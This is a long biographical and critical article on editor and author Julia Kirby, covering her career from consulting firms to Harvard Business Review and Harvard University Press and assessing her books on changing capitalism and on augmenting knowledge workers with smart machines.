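# Julia Kirby: Harvard Business Review editor, business author and book editor

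## An editing career from consulting firms to Harvard University Press

Julia Kirby is a senior editor at Harvard University Press and a writer on management. After sixteen years at accounting, computing and consulting firms, Kirby was an editor from 2000 to 2016 at Harvard Business Review, a management magazine published by an affiliate of Harvard Business School. Kirby has co-written two books. *Standing on the Sun* (2012), with Christopher Meyer, is about how capitalism changes as its center of gravity moves to fast-growing emerging economies. *Only Humans Need Apply* (2016), with Thomas Davenport of Babson College, is about smart machines, computer systems that take over judgment and decisions as well as routine work. The book is for knowledge workers, such as lawyers, analysts and editors, whose main work is handling knowledge and information. It advises employers to use machines to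 help people do more or better work (augmentation) rather than to do tasks in their place (automation).

The books are a small part of Kirby's career, which she has mostly spent working on other people's writing. European Forum Alpbach, which holds a yearly conference in the Austrian Alps, has published her CV, which runs as follows.

| Years | Employer | Position and city |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–1988 | Coopers & Lybrand (now part of PwC) | Manager, Cleveland |
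| 1988–1992 | Computer Sciences Corporation | Director, Cleveland |
| 1992–1996 | Ernst & Young | Director, Boston |
| 1996–2000 | Accenture | Thought Leadership Center, Boston |
| 2000–2016 | Harvard Business Review | Editor, Boston |
| From 2016 | Harvard University Press | Editor, Boston |

Accenture traded as Andersen Consulting until January 2001, so Kirby had left before the firm took its present name.

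### Research and publishing at the consulting firms

Clients can't inspect a consulting firm's advice before paying for it, so published research serves as a sample. An executive who reads a persuasive article on supply chains learns that the firm behind it employs people who understand them, and may call the firm. Consultants call this material thought leadership, and in the 1990s the large firms ran units with their own researchers, writers and editors to produce it. The name of Accenture's center referred to this purpose.

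The decade's leading example was business process reengineering, the idea that a company should redesign its work from scratch around computers instead of using them to speed up old procedures. Michael Hammer argued for it in Harvard Business Review in 1990, and three years later he and James Champy published a best-selling book on it. Champy headed CSC Index, a consulting subsidiary of Computer Sciences Corporation. Davenport worked on much the same idea at a research center that Ernst & Young ran in Boston. An article or book that caught on could bring in consulting work for years. Kirby was at Computer Sciences Corporation until 1992 and then at Ernst & Young in Boston, but the CV doesn't list a department at either firm, so any role in the reengineering boom would be a guess. Only the Accenture entry clearly shows that Kirby worked in a publishing unit.

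People moved quite freely between the firms and the magazines. Joel Kurtzman was at different times editor-in-chief of Harvard Business Review, founding editor-in-chief of the magazine Strategy + Business and a global partner at PricewaterhouseCoopers, according to Hachette Book Group's author page, *Joel Kurtzman*. Such moves made sense because both needed people who could turn a specialist's knowledge into something a busy manager would finish reading.

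Research of this kind can be biased, however, because a unit funded by consulting fees has a strong incentive to find problems the firm's consultants can fix and little reason to publish findings that would drive clients away. But consultants see inside many companies, which most academics do not, and can gather cases and surveys that a professor would struggle to pay for. An editor at a management magazine has to separate the useful material from the sales pitch. Kirby took up that job in 2000, after at least four years of helping to supply such material.

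### Sixteen years at Harvard Business Review

Harvard Business Review began in 1922 as a journal for students and businessmen. In the 1980s, its editor Theodore Levitt shortened the articles and set out to reach general readers. But its contributors are still mostly professors, consultants and executives who know their subjects and do not write for a living, so much of an editor's work is helping them write for those readers.

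A professor's paper usually reviews the earlier literature and explains a method before giving its finding, with qualifications. A manager wants the finding first, then enough evidence to believe it, then some idea of what to do about it. An executive's draft is more likely to offer plenty of experience but no general claim. So the editor begins by getting the author to state a claim that a manager could use and that the evidence supports. The editor then works on the order of the argument, helps choose the cases, makes cuts and often rewrites a good deal. The author has to approve all of this, because the piece carries the author's name. Editing this way can easily turn a result that held for one sample of companies into a rule for every company. The editor who pushes for a clear message is also the person best placed to notice when it goes beyond the evidence.

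According to *Julia Kirby*, a 2013 speaker's biography from the Massachusetts Conference for Women, Kirby took hundreds of authors through this process over thirteen years, on a wide range of topics but with a particular focus on the issues facing executive women. That count is rough, and speakers' biographies are promotional and unaudited. Still, even two hundred authors would average more than one a month, a believable load for a magazine editor who also handled books and blog posts.

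The CV lists Kirby only as "Editor" for the whole period, but Kirby held at least two posts. The summary of an article by Kirby in July 2005 gave the title as senior editor. By 2013 Kirby was editor at large, and that title still appeared in the byline of *Humans, How Do You Rate?*, a blog post that Davenport and Kirby published in August 2015.

The two jobs probably differed more in scope than in rank. Senior editors at the magazine can have defined areas of responsibility. Alison Beard's include leadership, organizational behavior and self-management, along with one section of the magazine, two of its regular departments and a share in two podcasts, according to MIT Technology Review's *Alison Beard*. As editor at large, according to the Massachusetts Conference for Women, Kirby could find and develop material on anything of interest to managers, and produced articles for the magazine,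 books for Harvard Business Review Press and posts for the website.

That breadth suited the direction the magazine had taken since 2009, when Adi Ignatius arrived from Time as editor in chief. He brought the print and digital staffs closer together and gave each issue a theme, and the magazine went from ten issues a year to six. Kirby's work also included producing books some years before she joined a book publisher.

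### Articles under Kirby's own name

The magazine's editors sometimes write for it themselves. In *Reinvention with respect*, Kirby (2001) interviewed Jim Kelly, the head of the parcel carrier UPS, about how a company that is already huge can keep growing in a mature business. Kelly discussed how difficult this is and explained why UPS was concentrating on expansion abroad.

Kelly had been chairman and chief executive of UPS since 1997, according to FreightWaves, a logistics news site, though a library catalogue describes Kelly as the company's president. Kelly started as a UPS driver in 1964 and retired on January 1, 2002, within about two months of the interview's publication. Post & Parcel's *UPS Is "Constructively Dissatisfied"*, a trade article on Kelly's successor, credits Kelly with turning a carrier of small packages into the world's largest private distribution operation, with services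 in more than 200 countries.

An interview like this is limited evidence about strategy. Kelly was describing Kelly's own decisions as chief executive, so readers learn the aims behind them and how Kelly saw the obstacles. However candid Kelly was, the interview can't establish whether the strategy caused the growth.

Four years later, Kirby (2005) took up that problem in *Toward a theory of high performance*. She asked what it means to call a company high-performing and why researchers find the question so hard. It is a reported article that compares other people's studies and offers no new data. By its account, hardly anyone had tried to answer the question before 1982, when Tom Peters and Bob Waterman published *In Search of Excellence*, a best seller about the habits of admired American companies. Several teams had tried since, among them John Kotter and Jim Heskett; Jim Collins and Jerry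 Porras; and Bill Joyce, Nitin Nohria and Bruce Roberson.

A researcher studying successful companies might pick those with the highest market value, those whose sales grew fastest, or those that simply survived, and each choice produces a different list. A company can double its sales while losing money on every order, or last a century and earn its owners less than a savings account would have. The period studied also matters, since a firm that looks excellent over five years may look ordinary over twenty, and there is no natural end point at which to judge it. The studies that Kirby compared define success differently, so they present different companies as models and report different patterns of activity and attitude among them.

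Kirby nevertheless concluded that each study had repaired some fault in the method of earlier ones, and that the field was moving by small steps toward a consensus theory of high performance. This view has some merit. Collins and Porras, for instance, compared each company they admired with a rival, which guards against mistaking a trait that all companies share for the reason the good ones succeed.

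But better methods solve only part of the problem. Most studies of this sort choose companies by their results and then look back for causes, relying heavily on interviews and press coverage from people who already know which companies succeeded. People tend to call a profitable company's culture strong and its leader decisive, but may see the same culture and leader as rigid once profits fall. Comparing successful companies with unsuccessful ones does not remove this bias, because it affects the descriptions of both. And if two studies use different definitions of success, their findings cannot simply be combined, however careful each study is. Kirby's account of the difficulties is therefore more convincing than the hope she ends with.

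At least one later study picked up that hope. *High Performance Organizations* covers much the same questions about which firms to analyze, for how long and by which measures. It then cites Kirby for the point that management experts keep building on one another's work, and proposes to continue that work.

### Harvard University Press

Kirby moved to Harvard University Press in the first half of 2016. The CV gives the year, and the byline on *Take This Job and Automate It* (2016), which Davenport and Kirby published on June 28, describes Kirby as a senior editor at the press and longtime contributor to Harvard Business Review. *Only Humans Need Apply* had come out in May. Vault, a careers website, and *Julia Kirby*, an author's note on an audiobook store, both call Kirby a contributing editor of the magazine as well as a senior editor at the press. A contributing editor is generally an outside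 writer with a standing connection to a magazine, so these descriptions are broadly consistent with the byline.

Harvard University Press, founded in 1913, is separate from Harvard Business Review Press, the magazine's own book publisher. It publishes for general readers as well as scholars. Harvard University Press's *Winter 2026* (2026), a seasonal catalogue, introduces the press with books such as John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, Stephen Jay Gould's *The Structure of Evolutionary Theory* and Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, all published before Kirby arrived. Management, the magazine's whole subject, is one of many that the press might cover.

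An acquiring editor finds authors, decides which projects to propose for publication and helps shape the manuscripts. This work also differs from magazine editing in its timing and in who makes the final decision. A magazine editor has an issue to fill and loses some weeks if an article goes wrong, while a book editor may back a project years before there is a manuscript. At a university press, the editor cannot accept a book alone. Outside scholars review the proposal or manuscript, and then a board of faculty members, called the Board of Syndics at Harvard, votes on whether to publish. The editor therefore has to persuade specialists that the book is sound and colleagues that it will find readers. Harvard Business Review does not use scholarly peer review, and its editors' own judgment counts for more.

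Another difference is that acquiring editors spend years building lists, groups of books in related fields that give a press its standing with authors and reviewers. Magazine editors have no close equivalent. University of Virginia Press' *American Society for Eighteenth-Century Studies 2026* (2026) describes an editor who acquires books on the early modern period, the history of science, the environmental humanities and contemporary culture, and connects them through a preference for interdisciplinary projects. Entitled Opinions' *Priya Nelson on academic publishing*, a radio conversation, introduces Nelson as a University of Chicago Press editor who acquires books for lists in anthropology and history and likes classic themes applied to contemporary issues.

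An editor may also work on a book from the start. In The Chronicle of Higher Education, a University of Chicago Press author recalled that Christie Henry, then an editorial director there, was involved with the project from its inception and brought enthusiasm and suggestions. This work would be familiar to someone from Harvard Business Review, where editors also help experts present their ideas in a form outsiders can follow, though in articles rather than books of several hundred pages.

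Kirby's job probably consists mainly of acquiring books, though this is an inference from her title, which is "Editor" on her CV and "Senior Editor" in her bylines. University presses commonly give such titles to people who acquire books, and call those who correct the text manuscript editors or copy editors.

Kirby's CV lists books and articles Kirby wrote but none Kirby edited, so the subjects of Kirby's list at Harvard are unclear. This is normal in publishing, where an editor's name seldom appears on the title page and authors usually thank their editors in the acknowledgments. A background in management is not enough to credit Kirby with the press's books on business or economics.

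Kirby has kept writing alongside the job. In *The Human Imperative*, Kirby and Straub (2021) set out questions for that year's Global Peter Drucker Forum, an annual management conference in Vienna that Richard Straub founded. The most recent dated notice of Kirby's position is Global Peter Drucker Forum (2025), which lists Kirby as a senior editor at Harvard University Press and the chair of two sessions. The Forum's printed program dates that meeting to November 6 and 7, 2025.

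## Standing on the Sun and the case for a changed capitalism

*Standing on the Sun* grew out of a conversation with Christopher Meyer, who became Kirby's co-author. In the summer of 2008, before the financial collapse, three editors from Harvard Business Review Press visited Meyer to ask which trends would shape business over the next few years. According to the book's *Acknowledgments*, which O'Reilly has online, Meyer was busy building a company and had no ready answer, but he did think of capitalism as an adaptive system that changes when its environment changes. That idea became the thesis of the book, which the press published in February 2012.

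The company was Monitor Talent, a unit of the consulting firm Monitor Group. In *Publication List*, Meyer names three earlier books, all written with Stan Davis. One of them, *It's Alive* (2003), is about the convergence of information, biology and business, so the evolutionary comparisons in *Standing on the Sun* continue an old interest of Meyer's.

Kirby, then at Harvard Business Review, was working with Meyer by April 2010, when the magazine published an article by the two of them. The book is credited to "Christopher Meyer with Julia Kirby". Such a "with" usually means that the first person supplied the main ideas and the second did much of the writing, and the text is consistent with that. O'Reilly's *Capitalism's New Center of Gravity*, an extract from the first chapter, opens with "Chris" on a first visit to Beijing in 1997, and the second chapter opens with "Chris" running a strategy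 meeting in Arizona in 1992. But Kirby was not a ghostwriter, since the magazine articles list both names side by side, and Kirby (2011), in *Capitalism Gone Wild*, presented the argument alone in a short video for the magazine.

### Capitalism as an adaptive system

The title comes from a physicist's remark, which Meyer repeated to Big Think, that Copernicus had to be standing on the sun to understand how the solar system worked. From the earth, the planets sometimes appear to stop and go backward, and Copernicus realized that much of this was an effect of the earth's motion. Meyer and Kirby think executives in rich countries make a similar mistake when they treat their own kind of capitalism as the fixed center and every other kind as a deviation from it.

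*Standing on the Sun* argues that very little about capitalism is fixed. Ann Graham's review in strategy+business, *A Global Mash-Up*, quotes the book's short list of fundamentals: faith in markets to allocate resources, private property, and some means of gathering capital for projects too big for one person. The book treats the rest, including how a company judges its own success, as custom. Companies try different customs, the ones that suit their surroundings grow, and others copy them, so different customs succeed when the surroundings change.

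Meyer and Kirby expected growth to move to poorer countries. *Capitalism 2.0*, Korn Ferry's review of the book, cites their projection that the high-income economies' share of world output would fall from 77 percent to 32 percent by 2050. Meyer and Kirby also expected information technology to shape the new economies as industrial technology had shaped the old ones. Entrepreneurs there would have less invested in existing methods, and Western companies would eventually have to compete with what those entrepreneurs developed.

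Meyer gave an example of this in an interview with the management writer Polly LaBarre. According to LaBarre's *Whose Capitalism is it Anyway* (2012), General Electric's engineers in Bangalore found that the company's $5,000 heart-monitoring machine was too expensive and too delicate for Indian villages. They designed a sturdy $500 version, and customers in Western Europe were soon buying 40 percent of the units. The example is good evidence that products can spread from poor countries to rich ones, but weaker evidence that capitalism changes in the process, since General Electric developed the machine to make money and its shareholders benefited as usual.

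The evolutionary argument also has a gap. It implies that capitalism will change, but not in which direction. Companies in fast-growing economies could just as well adapt to cheap labor, weak regulators or a powerful state, and many have. To show that capitalism will change for the better, Meyer and Kirby need more specific reasons, which they give with their three proposals: broader measures of success, collaboration alongside competition, and companies that take ownership of the harm they do.

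### Broader measures than return on equity

Return on equity is a company's yearly profit divided by the money its shareholders have in the business. A standard formula, the DuPont equation, which the book discusses, splits it into three parts:

return on equity = (profit ÷ sales) × (sales ÷ assets) × (assets ÷ equity)

The last part measures borrowing, which can make the ratio misleading. Suppose a company has $100 million of assets, no debt and a profit of $10 million. Its return on equity is 10 percent. If it borrows $50 million at 4 percent interest and uses the cash to buy back shares, profit falls to $8 million but equity falls to $50 million, so the return rises to 16 percent (ignoring tax). The company produces no more than before and is more likely to fail in a bad year.

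Meyer and Kirby compare this to the peacock's tail, most fully in "Runaway Capitalism", an article in Harvard Business Review for January–February 2012. Maital (2011), in *Runaway Capitalism*, presents the comparison as one between a flaw in evolution and a flaw in capitalism. Peahens prefer males with showy tails, so those males have more offspring. Sons inherit the tail and daughters inherit the preference, and over generations the tail can grow until it makes the bird easy prey. In business, investors favor a high return on equity, boards tie executives' pay to the share price, and executives push the ratio up even where that leaves too little money for innovation. The comparison is vivid, but the borrowing example makes the same point without it. It also makes the process look harder to stop than it is, because boards can rewrite pay contracts, while peahens can't choose which tails they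 prefer.

The book's alternative is to see results "in color", which means tracking the kinds of value that employees, customers and neighbors care about as well as profit. Natura, a Brazilian cosmetics company with $2.3 billion in sales, keeps accounts for people and the planet alongside its profits. Over 30 percent of its sales representatives leave each year, and Natura accepts the cost of replacing them on the grounds that they take useful skills into the wider population. Graham retells this without comment, but the example is doubtful because high turnover is normal in direct selling. It is hard to tell whether Natura is following a social policy or describing an industry norm in flattering terms.

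That doubt applies to broader measures in general. Profit is measured in money, but training, clean water and happiness have no common unit, so a manager judged on all of them can defend almost any decision by pointing to whichever measure improved. The economist Michael Jensen raised this objection in 2001. Measuring more things helps only if someone also decides how much each one counts.

### The invisible handshake

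Adam Smith described competitors who pursue their own gain but, as if led by an invisible hand, serve the public by lowering prices. Meyer and Kirby doubt that many large companies still compete this way. Constellation Research's *Runaway Capitalism* (2013), a report of a talk by Meyer, gives the telephone companies AT&T and Verizon as his example of "pseudocompetition". In his view, they spend billions on advertising more to make entry too expensive for newcomers than to win each other's customers.

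*Standing on the Sun* describes an "invisible handshake" that works alongside the invisible hand. A programmer improves open-source software at night, or a Bauhaus enthusiast corrects a Wikipedia article. No money changes hands, so the work doesn't appear in economic accounts, but each contributor trusts that strangers will add something worth more in return. Meyer told CFO magazine that this has become practical because copying information costs almost nothing and information gains value as more people share it. The book's example is Ushahidi, a platform that young Kenyan entrepreneurs built to turn reports from mobile phones into live maps of a crisis.

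The explanation also shows the idea's limits. Ambulances are expensive to make and cancer drugs are expensive to develop, and whoever pays for them has to recover the money somehow. Meyer expected a fight over this in medicine, with Indian and Chinese manufacturers preparing to sell cancer drugs at perhaps a fifth of the American price. Companies now pay programmers to do much of the work on open-source software because they sell something that depends on it, so the handshake, though real, often rests on ordinary profit-seeking.

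### Owning externalities

An externality is a cost or benefit of business activity that falls on others and is missing from the firm's accounts. A factory that empties its waste into a river saves the cost of treating it, while people downstream fall ill or lose fishing. Condon's *Is Climate Change an Externality* traces the idea to 1920, when the economist Arthur Pigou proposed a tax equal to the harm, so that the polluter would face the full cost of its product.

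Two years before the book, Meyer and Kirby argued in *Leadership in the age of transparency* (Harvard Business Review, April 2010) that companies should take on such costs willingly. They define corporate responsibility as the constant, voluntary absorption of externalities. Meyer told Big Think that a business has to answer only for itself and its own effects, not for society, and that it can sort these effects using four concentric circles with the business at the center. The next ring holds harms that the business directly causes and can measure, and it should take ownership of those. Further out are harms to which it contributes in ways nobody can measure exactly, where it should still act, and beyond them are remote effects that it should at least watch. The scheme gives managers a reason to deal with their company's own effects, such as its packaging, before they fund unrelated causes,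 such as an orchestra.

Meyer and Kirby expect companies to do this because measurement is cheap. Externalities last because the people who suffer them are scattered and seldom know who is to blame. A sensor on the river can show what is in the water, when it arrived and from which pipe, and someone with a phone can publish the reading. Customers may then buy elsewhere and voters may demand a law, so the factory loses sales or pays a fine for harm that only its neighbors used to bear. This part of the argument probably came from Meyer. Microsoft's *Shifting to greater transparency* (2009), a blog post from a year before the article, already has him talking about sensors cheap enough to use almost anywhere.

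A company with careless rivals still has a strong reason to wait. If two firms each earn 25 cents a bottle on the same detergent, and dealing properly with the empty bottle costs 20 cents, a firm that pays alone either gives up most of its profit or raises its price and loses customers to the other. Marquis adds in *We Pay for the Damage, They Keep the Profit* that the more harm a product does, the more a company saves by leaving others to pay for it. Companies are therefore least likely to act voluntarily where it would do the most good.

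Meyer's answer is that companies' calculations change when the harm they do is exposed. In Constellation Research's *Good Behavior is a Business Opportunity* (2016), he restated the argument he had made with Kirby that people who can see the harm will care more about it and will vote "with their wallets and ballots". He compared this to the early twentieth century, when antitrust and labor laws shifted power away from industrial companies. He and Kirby had not foreseen, he added, that firms such as Thomson Reuters would make a business of selling the information. *Standing on the Sun* also argues for acting early, because a company that waits until the law compels it will pay the cost anyway and get no credit.

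This answer works for some companies, such as famous brands with a reputation to lose and customers who can easily switch. It works much less well for a maker of industrial chemicals that shoppers have never heard of, or for carbon dioxide, which affects everyone whatever they buy. Relying on voters also gives up the voluntary part of the proposal, because voters act through laws. *Corporate Social Responsibility as Obligated Internalisation of Social Costs* (Johnston, Amaeshi and colleagues, 2019) proposes such a law, which would require companies to identify and absorb the social costs they create. The detergent maker needs a duty like this, or Pigou's tax, because either would also bind its careless rival.

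Later actions by companies and governments favor the lawyers' version. Nearly all of the world's largest companies now publish sustainability reports, so Meyer and Kirby were right that businesses would measure and disclose far more. In 2022 the European Union adopted a directive that would have required about 50,000 companies to report their effects on people and the environment. But in 2025 it postponed the requirement for most of them, and that December its lawmakers agreed to limit it to companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in yearly sales. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a climate disclosure rule in 2024 and stopped defending it in court a year later.

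Disclosing emissions is also not the same as taking ownership of them, since a company can publish all its emissions without paying for any. Meyer told LaBarre that Procter & Gamble and Unilever had committed to keeping their packaging out of landfill on a published schedule, but companies can easily weaken such promises. In 2024 Unilever dropped a later goal, to halve its use of new plastic by 2025, and replaced it with a 30 percent cut by 2026.

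### How reviewers received the book

Reviewers liked the examples more than the theory. Korn Ferry's reviewer called the book timely and astute and Meyer a sure-handed storyteller, but found the premise "not particularly original". Graham thought it full of fresh ideas, though disjointed and too fond of biology. Tom Otley, in Business Traveller's *Business book review Standing on the Sun*, was persuaded by the main thesis against his instincts, but less so by the closing predictions. LaBarre's praise was the warmest, but it calls for some caution because Meyer was a judge in a contest her organization ran. The publisher's blurbs call for more caution. IndiePubs' *Standing on the Sun* (2012), a sales page, quotes Graham's line about "a mash-up of provocative ideas" but omits her complaint that it leads to digressions.

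According to Meyer's biography on the website of EY (formerly Ernst & Young), the Financial Times listed the book among the best of 2012. The newspaper put it on the 16-title longlist for the business book award it ran with Goldman Sachs, as Hooks Book Events noted at the time, but the book did not reach the shortlist. Goldman Sachs (2012) announced the six shortlisted titles on September 14, and all six, which appear in *Best business books of the year* (2012), are by other authors. Constellation Research's report of Meyer's talk is therefore wrong to call the book shortlisted. "Among the best books" is a generous description of a place on the longlist, though Meyer may have meant the separate selection that the newspaper's critics make at the end of each year.

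## Thomas Davenport and the case for augmentation

Thomas Davenport had spent some thirty years studying how companies use computers before he and Kirby wrote about smart machines. A sociologist by training, he ran research at CSC Index and Ernst & Young. His *Curriculum Vitae* also lists a partnership at Accenture and, since 1999, a professorship at Babson College. In 2005 he and Jeanne Harris published an article on software that makes routine business decisions. They warned that a company with such software would have little need for entry-level staff and might later run short of experts. Davenport quoted this passage twenty years later in *AI and the Entry-Level Problem*.

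How Davenport and Kirby met is unclear. He calls her an "old friend" in *Decades of Fearing Automation but Hoping for Augmentation* but doesn't say where the friendship began. Both worked for Ernst & Young in Boston from 1992 to 1994 and for Accenture from 1998 to 2000, and he wrote regularly for Harvard Business Review while she edited there, so they had several chances to meet.

Davenport (2023), in *A decade of observing AI and work*, recalled that he and Kirby took up the subject after books such as Martin Ford's *Rise of the Robots* had made him pessimistic about jobs. They then interviewed managers and professionals about their plans for artificial intelligence and found very little large-scale automation. This order of events can't be quite right, since Ford's book came out only a month before their first article. The case for augmentation started from the interviews, but managers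 have good reason to tell a visiting professor that they are helping their staff and not replacing them. Davenport noted in the same piece that companies still said this, "at least for public consumption".

### Three eras of automation

Kirby and Davenport's first joint article, "Beyond Automation", appeared in Harvard Business Review in June 2015. It divides the history of automation into three eras. In the first, machines such as steam engines took over dirty, dangerous and exhausting work. In the second, during the twentieth century, computers took over dull work, including much of what clerks, bank tellers and airline reservation agents did. In the third, according to the summary in Electronic Design's *Consider robots your team members in a relay race*, machines make decisions, often faster and better than people.

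The scheme simplifies the history. Tractors were still replacing farm workers well into the twentieth century, and banks were using computers to score loan applicants long before 2015. But it does explain why lawyers and analysts had begun to worry. Farm workers' children could move to factories and factory workers' children to offices, but it is hard to say where office workers' children should go if machines take over decisions too.

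Davenport and Kirby argue that employers should ask what new things people could achieve with better machines, instead of which tasks machines could do more cheaply. They call this augmentation and define it by the employer's purpose. McGee's Musings' *Review* (2017) quotes the book: "The intent is never to have less work for those expensive, high-maintenance humans."

A definition based on intent is awkward because the same software can serve either purpose. In *Only Humans Need Apply*, the slides for a talk in Australia, Davenport (2016) predicted that we would need eight lawyers instead of ten. Suppose software lets each lawyer handle 25 percent more cases. Eight lawyers can then do the work of ten, and all ten keep their jobs only if clients bring in 25 percent more work. If the firm cuts two jobs, it has still augmented the remaining lawyers, because each does more than before.

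Bank tellers, Davenport's favorite example, show how much depends on demand. Vault's *How to prevent your job from being automated* quotes an interview in which he said that there were as many tellers in 2016 as in 1980, despite cash machines. The economist James Bessen has explained that cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Then customers moved to online banking and banks closed branches. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 600,000 tellers in 2007 and about 350,000 in 2022. Davenport was therefore wrong to write in 2023 that the machines had only slowed the growth in tellers' jobs.

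### Why rivals soon copy the savings

Employers need a reason to choose augmentation when automation is cheaper. Davenport and Kirby offered one in August 2015 in *Humans, How Do You Rate?*, a reply to the Fortune editor Geoff Colvin. In his book *Humans Are Underrated*, Colvin argues that empathy and storytelling will keep people employable, and that people will insist on human judges and doctors even where machines perform equally well. Davenport and Kirby found this plausible but thought it more a prediction than a finding. They thought the argument was important mainly because Colvin could reach managers through Fortune. Managers need convincing that workers are valuable, while workers are already eager to believe it.

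Davenport and Kirby argue to managers that software gives a company only a temporary advantage, because rivals soon buy similar systems. The first airline to use a computer to set seat prices or schedule crews saves money, but it loses its advantage once other airlines have the same savings. Good judgment and a staff that works well together, they argue, are much harder to copy. Davenport and Kirby's example, taken from Colvin, is Southwest Airlines, with its famously cheerful employees.

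This supports investing in people as well as machines, but does little to justify keeping people whom machines could replace. Once every rival has the cheaper system, an airline without it loses money, so they all have to automate even though none gains a lasting advantage. Southwest learned this in December 2022, when its crew-scheduling system could not keep up with a winter storm and it canceled more than 16,000 flights. In 2025 it announced that it would lay off about 15 percent of its corporate staff, the first mass layoffs in its history.

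### Five options, and an underwriter who takes them

*Only Humans Need Apply* followed in May 2016. Most of its advice is for workers, and it describes five ways they can respond to smart machines. In his talk, Davenport applied these to insurance underwriters, who decide whether to insure an applicant and at what price. Software can now make many of these decisions by applying rules to the applicant's data.

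| Option | What the worker does | What an underwriter might do |
|---|---|---|
| Step up | Takes a broad view of the automated work and decides where to extend it | Manage the whole portfolio of risks and watch for signs that the rules need changing |
| Step aside | Does work that people do better than computers | Concentrate on talking to agents and customers |
| Step in | Learns how the system works, checks it and corrects it | Become expert in the underwriting software and modify it when necessary |
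| Step narrowly | Specializes in a field too small to be worth automating | Insure only dry cleaners |
| Step forward | Builds the systems | Help an insurer or software company develop underwriting programs |

The options are more useful to one underwriter choosing a career than to a whole department. An insurer needs only a few people to oversee its portfolio, and there are a limited number of dry cleaners to insure. Davenport and Kirby expected most people to step in. But if the software makes most of the decisions, a few people may be able to check what once took fifty people to decide. In his slides, Davenport promised "a lot" of jobs working alongside smart machines but added that no one knew how many.

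Ten years later Davenport reviewed the list and judged that stepping in had become the usual course and stepping aside had grown harder, as he and Kirby had expected. In a 2025 post on Thinkers360, a directory of business speakers, he added that they had pictured people as co-pilots to the machine, while companies now sell the machine as the co-pilot. Stepping narrowly was the one option he thought probably mistaken. In 2016 a company had to pay programmers to build a system for each specialty, so a lawyer who handled only faulty garage-door openers looked safe. A general-purpose language model is trained on text about garage doors and many other subjects, and using it for one more specialty costs very little.

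*Just How Smart Are Smart Machines?*, which Davenport and Kirby published in MIT Sloan Management Review in spring 2016, was the companion article for employers. They sorted systems by task, from analyzing numbers to moving objects, and by how much the systems could do on their own, from supporting a person to learning from their surroundings. The managers they described did not expect machines to displace knowledge workers soon, so the practical question was which tools to buy now and which to watch.

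### Between mass unemployment and complacency

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that computers could take over jobs held by 47 percent of American workers, perhaps within a decade or two. Ford's book and Jerry Kaplan's *Humans Need Not Apply*, whose title Davenport and Kirby reversed for their own book, added to the alarm. Davenport and Kirby replied that computers replace tasks and seldom whole jobs. Economists working for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, made a similar point in 2016. They looked at what individual workers did, instead of treating everyone in an occupation alike, and estimated that 9 percent of jobs were at high risk.

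Davenport and Kirby also did not believe that new jobs would appear by themselves as they had after earlier inventions. Davenport told the Wall Street Journal that people who lose jobs to machines "tend to lose them for the rest of their lives". He wrote in his slides that higher productivity would pay for retraining "if we want to", so the outcome would depend on employers and governments.

In June 2016 Davenport and Kirby conceded that automation would eliminate some knowledge jobs. Their example in *Take This Job and Automate It* was compliance, the work of proving to regulators that a company follows the rules. Compliance is full of fixed rules and well-ordered data, and banks had begun to use software that reads documents to check for money laundering. "There will undoubtedly be layoffs," they wrote. They regretted the layoffs for the workers' sake but less for the economy's, citing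 Peter Drucker's complaint that regulation wastes educated people on "essentially sterile pursuits". They argued that machines could free those people for more valuable projects and augment human work "on an epic scale".

That last step stretches the word too far. A compliance officer who loses a job to software has gained nothing from it, and calling this augmentation assumes that the officer will find better work elsewhere. Davenport and Kirby otherwise avoid such confidence in new jobs. The forecast also did not come true in the following years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted fewer than 300,000 compliance officers in 2016 and more than 350,000 in 2023, probably because the rules multiplied faster than the software could handle them.

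Press reports exaggerated the concession. *Meet your new underwriter* (2017), in the insurance trade magazine Carrier Management, noted that the news site Quartz had cited the Harvard Business Review version as evidence that machines would upend insurance and finance, although Davenport and Kirby had been "far less emphatic".

They also objected to linking automation with a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. On *Automation, Jobs, & the Future of Work (and Income)*, a podcast from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (Davenport, Kirby and Chokshi, 2016), they called the link unnecessary, depressing and even damaging, because people need work for structure, identity and meaning as well as money. The point about meaning is sound, but a person without a job still has to pay rent, and a basic income does not stop anyone from working. Davenport later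 moved some way toward the other side, writing in 2023 that we should start preparing to give people "money to live on and something useful to do" for when jobs run short.

### Reception, and the "finalist" claim

Reviewers liked the practical advice. Business Standard's *Human factors in the automation debate* contrasted the book's real cases with "scarily sensational" books on the subject. A columnist in Canadian Lawyer had welcomed the 2015 article for its "shiny optimism" after a series of wearying predictions about the legal profession. McGee's Musings praised the book for going through jobs task by task but found the five labels "a little cute".

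Hill's (2016) Financial Times review of *Only Humans Need Apply* began with Garry Kasparov's 1997 chess match against the computer Deep Blue. According to an IBM executive, a software bug made the computer play a random move, which Kasparov took for deep strategy, and he later made a damaging mistake. Hill used the story to illustrate the book's warning that people may give in to machines too easily.

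Davenport wrote in 2026 that the book "didn't sell terribly well". He blamed its optimism rather than its prose, since readers seem to prefer frightening books and "Julia is a great writer".

Kirby's CV at European Forum Alpbach lists the award "Finalist, FT Best Business Books, 2016". The Financial Times ran a business book prize with the consulting firm McKinsey that year, but *Only Humans Need Apply* is not among the 15 longlisted books in Porchlight Books' *The 2016 Financial Times and McKinsey Business Book of the Year Award* (2016) or the six finalists in Authorlink's *Financial Times and McKinsey Announce Shortlist for 2016 Business Book* (2016). Hill (2016) does include it in *Best books of 2016*, the newspaper's year-end selection, and calls it "a fine call to action for flesh-and-blood workers". That selection has no finalists, and Hill uses the word only for a book on the prize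 shortlist. The CV entry seems to confuse the two lists.

### Do people and machines together do best?

Davenport's "classic" example of augmentation was freestyle chess, in which players may consult computers. A person with several chess programs could beat both a grandmaster and a program playing alone, because the person knew each program's weaknesses and could choose among its suggestions. This was true in 2005, when two American amateurs with ordinary computers won a freestyle tournament. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little.

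Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT tested the general claim in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured how people performed alone, how the machine performed alone and how the two performed together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

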